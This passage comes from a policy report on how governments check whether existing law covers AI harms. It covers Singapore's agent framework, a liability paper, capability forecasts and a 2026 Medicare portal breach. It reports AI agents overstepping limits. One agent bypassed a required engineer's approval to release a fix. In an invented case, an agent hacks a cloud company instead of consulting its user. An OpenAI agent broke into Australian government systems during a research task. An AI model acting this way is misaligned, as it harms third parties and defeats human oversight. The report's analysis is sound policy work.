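When there are too few data, researchers often ask experts for estimates, such as the chance that a dam will fail. Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for collecting these estimates while limiting two common errors: people defer to the most senior or confident member of a group, and most people are too sure of their own estimates. Each expert first gives an estimate alone, preferably with a range. The organisers then show everyone the anonymous answers, often with the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise their estimate privately before the organisers combine the results.

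Some versions add calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. If an expert gives 20 ranges and claims 90 per cent confidence in each, about 18 should contain the true value. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers can give her other answers less weight. A survey about law could simply ask whether certain conduct is already an offence in Australia.

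The stress test had some of these features. Good Ancestors defined each threat, set a deadline and numerical thresholds, kept likelihood separate from severity, and made its method and scenarios available so that government agencies could repeat the exercise. Its accounts of the survey describe a single round of answers, with no feedback, revision or calibration questions. It reported the share of experts in each broad band, which shows how much the experts' answers varied but not how unsure each expert was.

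The following year, Saeri, who had contributed to the stress test, helped lead a larger study. It used the Delphi method, which surveys experts in repeated anonymous rounds, and 272 experts took part in three rounds (University of Queensland, 2026). MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that each expert divided 100 per cent probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore put 30 per cent on substantial harm and 5 per cent on catastrophic harm without the first figure being mistaken for the second, which solves the problem with the stress test's paired questions.

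The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), also covered a future in which governments and companies take practical steps to reduce the risks. The experts expected less severe harm in that scenario, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities above 10 per cent. A gap analysis needs an estimate of this kind because it indicates how much of a harm new rules might prevent. The stress test's figures describe only the measures already in place.

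The two panels agreed on the main danger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists dangerous capabilities among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. This gives the stress test some support, but less than an independent study would, because the same research community was involved in both. The repeated rounds of a Delphi study like MIT's also tend to bring answers closer together, whether or not the group is moving towards the truth. And the MIT study was international, so it provides no second opinion on Australian law.

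### The official response

The Productivity Commission listed Good Ancestors among the participants who opposed delaying mandatory rules, but did not discuss the survey when it set out its approach to AI regulation in December 2025. It wanted each gap analysis done by the agency or regulator that already had expertise in the relevant use of AI. Sadler complained that the harms in his survey had no such agency. The Commission's procedure does not really address this complaint, because it assigns work by use, and a model that can help to make a weapon is dangerous before anyone uses it. His claim that nobody is in charge is about regulators' remits, so anyone can check it by reading the statutes, and its truth does not depend on how many of the 64 experts agreed.

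The National AI Plan included the AI Safety Institute that the charity had requested, but not the AI Act. The government changed its position on mandatory rules in November 2026, after several hacking incidents, one involving an Australian government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced compulsory safeguards for AI companies and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Dynamic Business's *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that the government was also considering making it a crime for AI companies to fail to take reasonable precautions against their models causing harm. Such an offence could apply even when the user of an AI agent did not intend it to break into a system.

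## Supervised trials and single-issue amendments, mainly in Singapore

Australian officials looked for gaps before the government decided whether to write new rules for AI. Singapore's regulators have mostly started by publishing voluntary advice, or letting companies try a product under supervision, and observing the results. Parliament amends a statute when one particular harm turns out not to be covered. In mid-2026 the country still had no comprehensive AI statute, according to *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown.

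In July 2026 a member of parliament, Alex Yeo, asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) answered that this depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The government will act if they do not "and a suitable response can be designed". After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, another member asked whether Singapore would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) began its reply by saying that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. Under this approach, officials may agree that there is a gap in existing measures but leave it open because nobody has worked out how to regulate the harm.

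In its July answer, the ministry also explained that Singapore starts with guidelines because they bring in feedback that helps with later policy, even though regulators may not expect companies to comply at first. The guidelines are therefore partly a way of collecting evidence, so it matters which companies respond.

### No published gap analysis

Singapore has published no economy-wide gap analysis for AI. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn its voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) named no trigger and said it would keep watching how each sector used agents. The next day Cai Yinzhou, another member, asked whether the ministry had assessed how well existing law covers serious harm that language models cause despite reasonable precautions. MDDI (2026) listed laws that could apply, including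 those on online crime and misinformation and the general principles of tort and contract. It cited no assessment, and said it would continue to study whether there were "any accountability gaps".

Officials may well do this work internally, since the ministry's test requires somebody to judge whether existing measures are adequate. But outsiders cannot see which harms they considered and dismissed. The Australian reviews left a lot out, but the reviewers listed their exclusions.

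### Three repairs for fake images

Singapore's 2019 misinformation law lets ministers order people to correct or remove a false statement of fact when the public interest requires it. The government thought this power was adequate for individual falsehoods but wanted a more specific one for fake videos of election candidates. Such videos had appeared in other countries' elections, and fraudsters had used fakes of Singapore's leaders to advertise investments.

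In October 2024 Singapore's Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act. It bans online election advertising that uses digitally generated or manipulated content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something the candidate never said or did. The ban covers Photoshop edits as well as cloned voices, and it applies even if the fake flatters the candidate. It runs from the writ of election to the close of polling. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order a platform to remove the content, and a platform that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The Act does not cover a fake published two months before the writ, or a fake of somebody who is not standing.

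The Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025 repaired a defect in a single definition. Since 2020 it had been an offence to distribute an intimate image of a person without consent, including an image *altered* to appear to show the victim. The drafters named no technology, but the word "altered" implied an original picture. That suited the fakes of the time, which were made by pasting a face onto existing footage. An image generator can produce a new picture from a written description, and it was uncertain whether such a picture was "altered". This kind of uncertainty is the second of Bennett Moses's four problems. Parliament resolved it in November 2025 by making clear that the definition includes wholly synthetic images.

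In the same month Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which deals mainly with enforcement. The victim of a fake image could already go to the police or to court, but copies spread while she waited. The Act provides for a commission that can order platforms to remove harmful material and gives victims new grounds to sue.

These three amendments are narrow, and the election ban went from bill to law in about five weeks. In each case the harm had already appeared, in Singapore or abroad, so legislators knew what they were trying to stop. None of the three came out of a supervised trial, and it is hard to see how one could have, since people who make fake nude images, for example, would not volunteer for supervision.

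### Driverless vehicles under temporary rules

Self-driving vehicles suit supervised trials much better. Singapore's Road Traffic Act, like its British counterpart, was written for vehicles with human drivers. In February 2017 Parliament amended it to recognise vehicles without a human driver, and to let the transport minister make rules for trials and exempt them from parts of the Act. Under the rules that followed in August, a company needed authorisation for its trial and had to take out insurance or lodge a deposit. It also had to record data from the vehicle and report accidents.

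Lawyers call this arrangement a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes or adapts the rules and observes the result. Financial regulators in London and Singapore made the idea popular in 2016 as a way to test new financial products. In a trial of driverless vehicles, the exemptions a company needs show lawyers which rules assume a driver, even before the first vehicle moves. The trial shows much less about missing rules, because companies have little reason to point them out.

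The government intended the sandbox to last five years, after which it would either propose permanent legislation or ask Parliament for more time. The sandbox was still in use in May 2026, when the Ministry of Transport began work on a permanent law that would draw on its lessons (*Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore’s Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Singapore has taken about as long as Britain, which began with hypothetical cases rather than a sandbox. The temporary rules ensured that someone could pay for an accident but did not settle who was at fault, a question the Singapore Academy of Law examined in 2020 and left open.

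### The framework for AI agents

On 22 January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications and promotes the digital economy, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA built on its 2020 framework for older kinds of AI and took comments from government agencies and companies. The new framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, keep people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it does.

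Under the framework, owners should not give a web search tool to a coding assistant that doesn't need one. A person should approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and unusual ones, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, admitted that the framework was not as "fleshed out" as the government would like, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). She thought it better to state some expectations while companies were still designing their systems. A few months earlier, she had argued for acting early on agents because governments had acted too late on scams and misinformation, Singapore Law Watch reported.

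The framework does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Young (2026) reported in *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* that Teo said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection law still applied however a company provided its service. That is a reasonable answer for the company's own customers, since a passenger can complain about the airline if its agent books the wrong flight, but it does not help strangers whom the agent harms.

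The government's view of agents also seems to have shifted. In October 2025 MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many of the risks were extensions of existing challenges, so existing guidelines and regulations applied, though it was reviewing how to adapt them. In July 2026 Teo said that existing risk frameworks mostly assumed a human was involved in the decision, according to Fintech News Singapore. She said the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood", in a speech also covered in Young (2026), *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. The two statements are compatible, but in the second the minister identified an assumption that does not hold for agents.

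### What companies reported back

IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May 2026 after hearing from more than 60 companies. The new version adds risks that arise when many agents interact. It also advises companies to track how often and how quickly human reviewers overrule an agent, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking the agent's work.

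It also added case studies. In one, Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

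This example could help regulators draft rules on human approval, because it shows that a company can sort its tasks by reversibility and roughly where one company drew the line. But IMDA asked for examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose agent had deleted its customer records would have nothing suitable to submit and good reason not to disclose the failure. The published cases are therefore weak evidence about how often agents go wrong.

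Failures do come up in other settings. A group of lawyers that IMDA convened in spring 2026 heard about an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The agent needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix, but he was off work in another time zone. It bypassed the approval step and released the fix anyway. The group's paper does not name the company.

### The closest thing to a gap analysis

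IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is the closest Singapore has come to publishing a gap analysis. For the paper, more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives asked whether existing law could attribute every incident involving an agent to a person or organisation. They considered only private law, leaving out criminal law, data protection and insurance, and made no policy recommendations. The Personal Data Protection Commission issued a separate AI publication at about the same time (Latham & Watkins, *Singapore AI Guidance*, 2026).

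In an invented case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent and tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document held by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so it hacks into the company's servers. The company loses money, and strangers whose data leaks become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that it should consult Alice, but it went ahead because it judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

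| What the cloud company must prove in negligence | Why that is difficult |
|---|---|
| Someone owed it a duty of care | It had no close relationship with the agent's provider, and a duty this wide might be owed to everyone |
| That person was careless | Nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable, and every party may have taken them |
| The carelessness caused the loss | The model's training, the provider's design and Alice's instructions all contributed, and the agent's written reasoning may not be an accurate record |
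| The type of loss was foreseeable | Hacking is an abnormal escalation from booking a class |

Most of the group thought courts could deal with many cases by developing existing principles, much as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded for English law two months later. They also expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties. Members disagreed about harm that nobody foresaw. Some argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. Unless the type of harm is defined, though, this argument would make almost any loss foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

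The paper also describes a real case that shows how an old rule can depend on how software used to work. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To cancel the trades, one party had to show that the other had known of the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do. An AI agent may make a choice that its programmer never considered, so the same test could let the company that controls the agent avoid responsibility because it did not expect that choice.

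The group considered strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Some members liked that it could compensate victims quickly, perhaps with one company paying first and recovering the money from the others. Others feared open-ended liability and thought the rule would treat careful developers no better than careless ones. The members included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which might have to pay under such a rule. The paper does not attribute opinions to individual members, so readers cannot tell how closely members' views matched their employers' interests.

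IMDA left criminal law and the most advanced models for later work. Its paper shows legislators where a claim would probably fail. A group of lawyers found this by using a hypothetical case, and the companies' case studies would not have revealed it.

### The financial regulator

Finance has moved furthest from observation to firm expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how major banks used AI in 2024, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS based its proposed guidelines on that review. MAS consulted on the guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. In March a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced a handbook on managing AI risk. The handbook is part of a toolkit that covers agents as well as older AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*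 (2026).

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. MAS cannot prosecute a bank for ignoring guidelines, but it can lower its assessment of the bank's risk management, which banks take seriously.

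This evidence is better than IMDA's because a supervisor can examine a bank even if the bank is unwilling. The process is slow, however. Four years will have passed between the review and the last of the guidelines, and the banks MAS studied in 2024 had little experience of AI agents. Much of the economy, including online shops that use agents, cannot take this route because it has no comparable supervisor.

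### Britain's AI Airlock

In 2024 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. The regulator works with each manufacturer on how it could prove that its product is safe, using simulations and, where possible, real clinical settings. Joining does not exempt a product from device law or amount to approval.

The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot in December 2024:

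- a Philips tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report;
- Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to deteriorate;
- SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national treatment guidelines;
- OncoFlow, which helps to plan cancer care;
- FAMOS, which monitors other AI products in hospitals for a decline in accuracy.

The gaps the pilot explored mostly concern proof. A manufacturer must already show that its device performs as intended, but there is no agreed way to show this for a language model that occasionally invents a finding, or to explain a prediction well enough for a doctor to know when to distrust it. Accuracy can also drift after sale, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The manufacturer is legally required to monitor its device, but the hospital holds most of the data that would reveal the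 drift. Reading the regulations would not have revealed the practical details of these enforcement gaps.

The Airlock is much less likely to find a coverage gap. Companies apply to it because they expect the MHRA to regulate them, so whether device law covers the product is largely settled before the trial begins. The "wellbeing" chatbots that worried Smakman would not be in the Airlock, because their makers say they are not medical. A second phase, with seven technologies, included software that writes clinical notes. In Australia, the TGA needed users to tell it what such software actually did. A company that denies its product is a device would be unlikely to volunteer to demonstrate it.

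Staffing is a further limit, since the MHRA's small team for AI devices can supervise only a few products at a time.

### Rare harms and crowded markets

Small trials can miss serious harms even when the right company volunteers. Singapore's driverless shuttle in the Punggol district carried about 740 riders in its test phase before it opened to the public in April 2026, and 99 per cent of those who gave feedback would recommend it, Southeast Asia Infra reports. That is encouraging evidence about comfort and convenience, but not much evidence about rare accidents. If a fault injured someone once in 10,000 rides and each rider took one trip, the chance of seeing even one such injury in the test phase was about 7 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 rides. Engineers can also use the vehicles' data to count near misses, which helps, but the regulator then has to know which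 near misses matter.

Other harms do not occur at the scale of a trial. IMDA, like the Law Commission, gives the example of competitors' agents that settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude. Each company could test its own agent for months and find nothing wrong. To detect this, a regulator would need several competitors to agree to put their agents into the same trial.

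## Forecasting capabilities and deciding when to look again

A supervised trial needs a product that already exists. To deal with later products, a review needs a forecast of what AI may be able to do by the time Parliament acts, and a rule for reopening its findings if the forecast proves wrong. Britain and Australia now collect plenty of evidence about future capabilities, but little of it seems to have reached their reviews of the law.

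The OECD treats forecasting and deciding when to review a rule as parts of one process. Its 2024 framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes forecasting and horizon scanning, the routine collection of early signs of technical change for policy use. Agile regulation means that governments keep checking whether a rule works and revise it as they learn. The framework is sensible but very general, and it gives lawyers no guidance on how a forecast should change their reading of a statute.

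### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science advises British ministers on scientific questions, including long-term ones. Between April and September 2023 it consulted more than 50 experts about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It noted that there was not yet an agreed way to measure a model's most dangerous characteristics, which is a problem for any rule that depends on measuring them.

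In the same year the Government Office for Science built scenarios for 2030 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* did not come out until April 2025. In June 2026 the office replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030*, for which it rewrote all the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

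The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and it assumes that the British government does not intervene. Leaving out intervention suits a gap analysis, in which a reviewer could check whether an assumption behind existing law holds in each scenario. The table does this for two assumptions.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | "A person checks most important steps" | "Expert hacking needs a human expert" |
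|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and people give AI limited autonomy | Mostly holds | Fails |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely available models nearly match the best | Uncertain | Fails |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, with people kept involved | Holds | Fails |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, mostly without people | Fails | Fails |
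| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and resists control | Fails | Fails |

The assumption that skilled hackers are rare fails in every scenario, because AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity even in the mildest one. A department whose law relies on that assumption can start work without knowing which scenario will occur. The assumption about human checks fails in only two or three scenarios, so a department might reasonably wait, provided it decides now what evidence would prompt it to act.

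The mildest scenario also includes many young people who depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. British lawyers had already found that the law protects such users poorly, so a reviewer would have reason to take that gap seriously even without expecting rapid progress.

No published legal review appears to have started from either set of scenarios. The office reports that departments have widely used the first set to test policies, but it mentions no review of legislation when it introduces the new one. The closest link is the 2025 set's suggestion that policymakers may need to review standards for privacy, data use and cross-border transfers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*.

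### What the institutes and regulators watch

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. The institute's first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

Security officials act quickly on evidence of this kind. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*,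 an AI model had broken into such a network on every run, and the centre now considered a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The advice concerned organisations' own security, but all three finished Australian reviews of the law also date from 2025. By the same reasoning, at least the parts of those reviews that depend on what software can do would need to be reopened.

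Australia's AI Safety Institute is newer. Besides supporting regulators, its tasks include advising on legislative updates, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Its first publication, a report by the Gradient Institute in August 2026, deals with AI agents that meet other organisations' agents. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the researchers considered agents governed by a single organisation, agents under federated governance, and agents in open environments such as the internet. For each setting, they identified possible failures, who could apply a control, and where nobody currently can. This is a large part of a gap analysis for agents, but it doesn't cover what the law requires. A lawyer would still have to ask whether any statute makes somebody responsible in each place where nobody can act.

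A regulator that scans its own field can directly assess whether existing law covers what it finds. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial markets, placed AI-driven financial services on the "regulatory perimeter" in its outlook for 2026 and warned of uncertainty and unlicensed activity there, according to the trade site CoinGeek. That is a clearer legal finding than either institute has produced, though it covers one sector and looks only a year ahead. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025) made a broader criticism, that the government's response to AI dealt with immediate risks but more work was needed to anticipate future harms.

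### How far AI moves during one review

Australia took 30 months to get from its June 2023 consultation to its December 2025 plan. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a review that takes T months.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time human experts on software tasks, or estimate the time where they have no reliable timings, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. They call this length the system's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes much faster than the human would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

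METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023. At that rate, it would double almost seven times during a 30-month review, growing about 125-fold. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate and gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026. That makes 6.4 doublings over the same period, or growth of about 83-fold. At these rates, if an AI system could do a five-minute task when the review opened, its successors could do tasks of seven to ten hours when the review closed.

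| Published estimate | Doubling time (d) | Growth in 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 20-fold |
| UK institute, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 13-fold |
| UK institute, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 83-fold |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 4.3 months | 125-fold |

The result is very sensitive to d. The British institute's two estimates are only three months apart, but one gives six times as much growth as the other. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. Even so, a 10 per cent error in a doubling time of 131 days would put the growth over 30 months anywhere between about 80-fold and 215-fold.

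Recent progress has been faster than either current estimate suggests. The Government Office for Science cites METR's time horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five hours two and a half months earlier, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

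At this rate, the measure quadruples in about nine months, which gives reviewers a rough deadline if they want to report before then. Capabilities also spread while a review is under way. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, a skill that only one company's model has at the start of a 30-month review will reach models anyone can download about two years before the review ends.

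### What a time horizon says about legal risk

An 83-fold increase does not mean that AI is 83 times as dangerous, or even 83 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's results without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with human time. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Unlike much ordinary work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam thinks the gap is widening.

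A more basic problem for lawyers is that even a very short task can open a legal gap. A doctor can choose a medicine in a few minutes, so the prescribing agent described earlier could disrupt prescription rules with a very modest time horizon. Time horizon also doesn't measure whether anyone uses the capability, how many people it could hurt, or whether a victim could prove anything.

The trend is more useful for testing rules that rely on work being slow, expensive or supervised, as the old American cattle laws relied on fences being expensive. If breaking into a network used to take an expert a week, a small cybercrime unit was perhaps enough, and a lengthening cyber horizon is a good reason to check whether it still is. A law that relies on a supervisor noticing mistakes along the way becomes doubtful once an agent does ten hours' worth of human work between checks. A reviewer can use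 the trend to decide which rule to look at again, and roughly how soon, but not to decide whether the rule has failed.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The British institute had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

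### Five ways to reopen a review

A reviewer can record the assumption behind each finding and the evidence that would overturn it. But someone must then be required to check whether that evidence has appeared, and legislatures can impose that duty in several ways.

**Fixed review dates.** Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 required an independent review within three years of the Act taking effect. The government brought the review forward, and in October 2024 the reviewer, Delia Rickard, recommended the duty of care for digital platforms that Treasury later mentioned. Parliament has to set a fixed date without knowing when the technology will change, and at METR's rate, three years is long enough for more than 300-fold growth. But a fixed date makes a government review the law even when it would rather not, and ministers can bring the review forward, as they did here.

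**Expiry clauses.** In July 2014 the British Parliament passed an emergency law in a few days that let ministers make phone and internet companies keep records of customers' communications. The law was due to expire at the end of 2016, which forced Parliament to debate the subject properly and pass a fuller replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act, shortly before the deadline. But renewal can become routine. Singapore's Parliament has kept renewing the Criminal Law (Temporary Provisions) Act, a 1955 law that allows detention without trial. Defenders of expiry clauses reply that a minister must at least justify each extension.

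Expiry dates suit sandboxes better than safeguards, because the ordinary rules apply again when an exemption lapses, whereas people may be left unprotected when a safeguard does. Singapore's exemption for driverless vehicles, for example, would have lapsed without an extension, returning them to the ordinary rules.

**Powers to amend by regulation.** Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people safeguards when a significant decision about them is made without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. If companies began to employ reviewers who approved an AI system's decisions within seconds, ministers could specify that this does not count, without a new Act.

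They could also rule that it *was* enough, and Parliament would have little chance to stop them. Members can accept or reject such regulations but cannot normally amend them, and the House of Commons did not reject any for more than forty years after 1979. The usual safeguard is to keep the power narrow and require both Houses to approve its use. The 2025 Act does this reasonably well, since the power covers one concept and the regulations need a vote. A general power to rewrite any statute that AI had made obsolete would be much harder to defend.

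**Technical thresholds.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the American government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold. Officials like such numbers because a company knows its figure before it releases the model, and because tests of ability can reach their limit. But developers learn to get more ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Government Office for Science notes that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly, but President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued.

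A trigger requires somebody to act when a test gives a certain result or a certain kind of incident occurs. The clearest recent example of a test-based trigger is in a company policy, not a law. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

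In autumn 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders could not easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

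A trigger in law would therefore need a public body that could demand the evidence and decide whether the threshold had been met. Neither the British nor the Australian institute has that power. A confidential finding could still start a legal review, since officials can reconsider a statute without publishing the company's secrets.

Incidents are easier to recognise than test results. Under Britain's rules on major industrial accidents, a company that stores large quantities of dangerous substances must review its safety report at least every five years, after a major accident at the site, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge make a review necessary. A legislature could give a government department similar duties for its gap analysis. If a government waits for an incident, somebody has to be hurt first, and under pressure it may legislate for the last accident. The industrial rules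 partly avoid these problems because new knowledge is enough to require a review. In AI, a near miss or a published test could also prompt a review, if the law named an official who had to respond.

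## A real incident as a test: the 2026 Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while doing a research task. OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then reviewed both the law and the government's response. Its officials could examine a real intrusion and dated emails, whereas earlier reviewers had relied on statutes, forecasts or hypothetical scenarios.

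### What happened

The agent was an unreleased internal OpenAI version that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes figures. The agent got behind the public pages, read parts of the internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI's investigators found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted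 data or kept a way back in. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that tracks incidents with AI agents, counts four Australian government systems that the agent reached that month.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion | 54 |
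| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
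| 24 September | PM&C publishes terms of reference for a review | 97 |

OpenAI found the intrusion only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It then waited four weeks to tell the Australians. It has since said that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent the notice to a public inbox for reporting security weaknesses, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the intrusion.

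OpenAI apologised on 29 September and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The following week, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's committee on AI and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

### The law as it stood in June

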